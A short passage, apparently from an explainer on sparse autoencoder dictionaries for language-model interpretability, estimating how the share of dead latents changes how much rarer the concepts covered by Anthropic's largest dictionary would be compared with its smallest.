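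The clearest benefit of a wider dictionary is that it covers rarer concepts, but how much rarer depends heavily on how many latents are dead. If only 7% of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary had died, as in OpenAI's, the frequency rule implies that it would have covered concepts about 30 times rarer than Anthropic's smallest dictionary did, instead of 11 times rarer.
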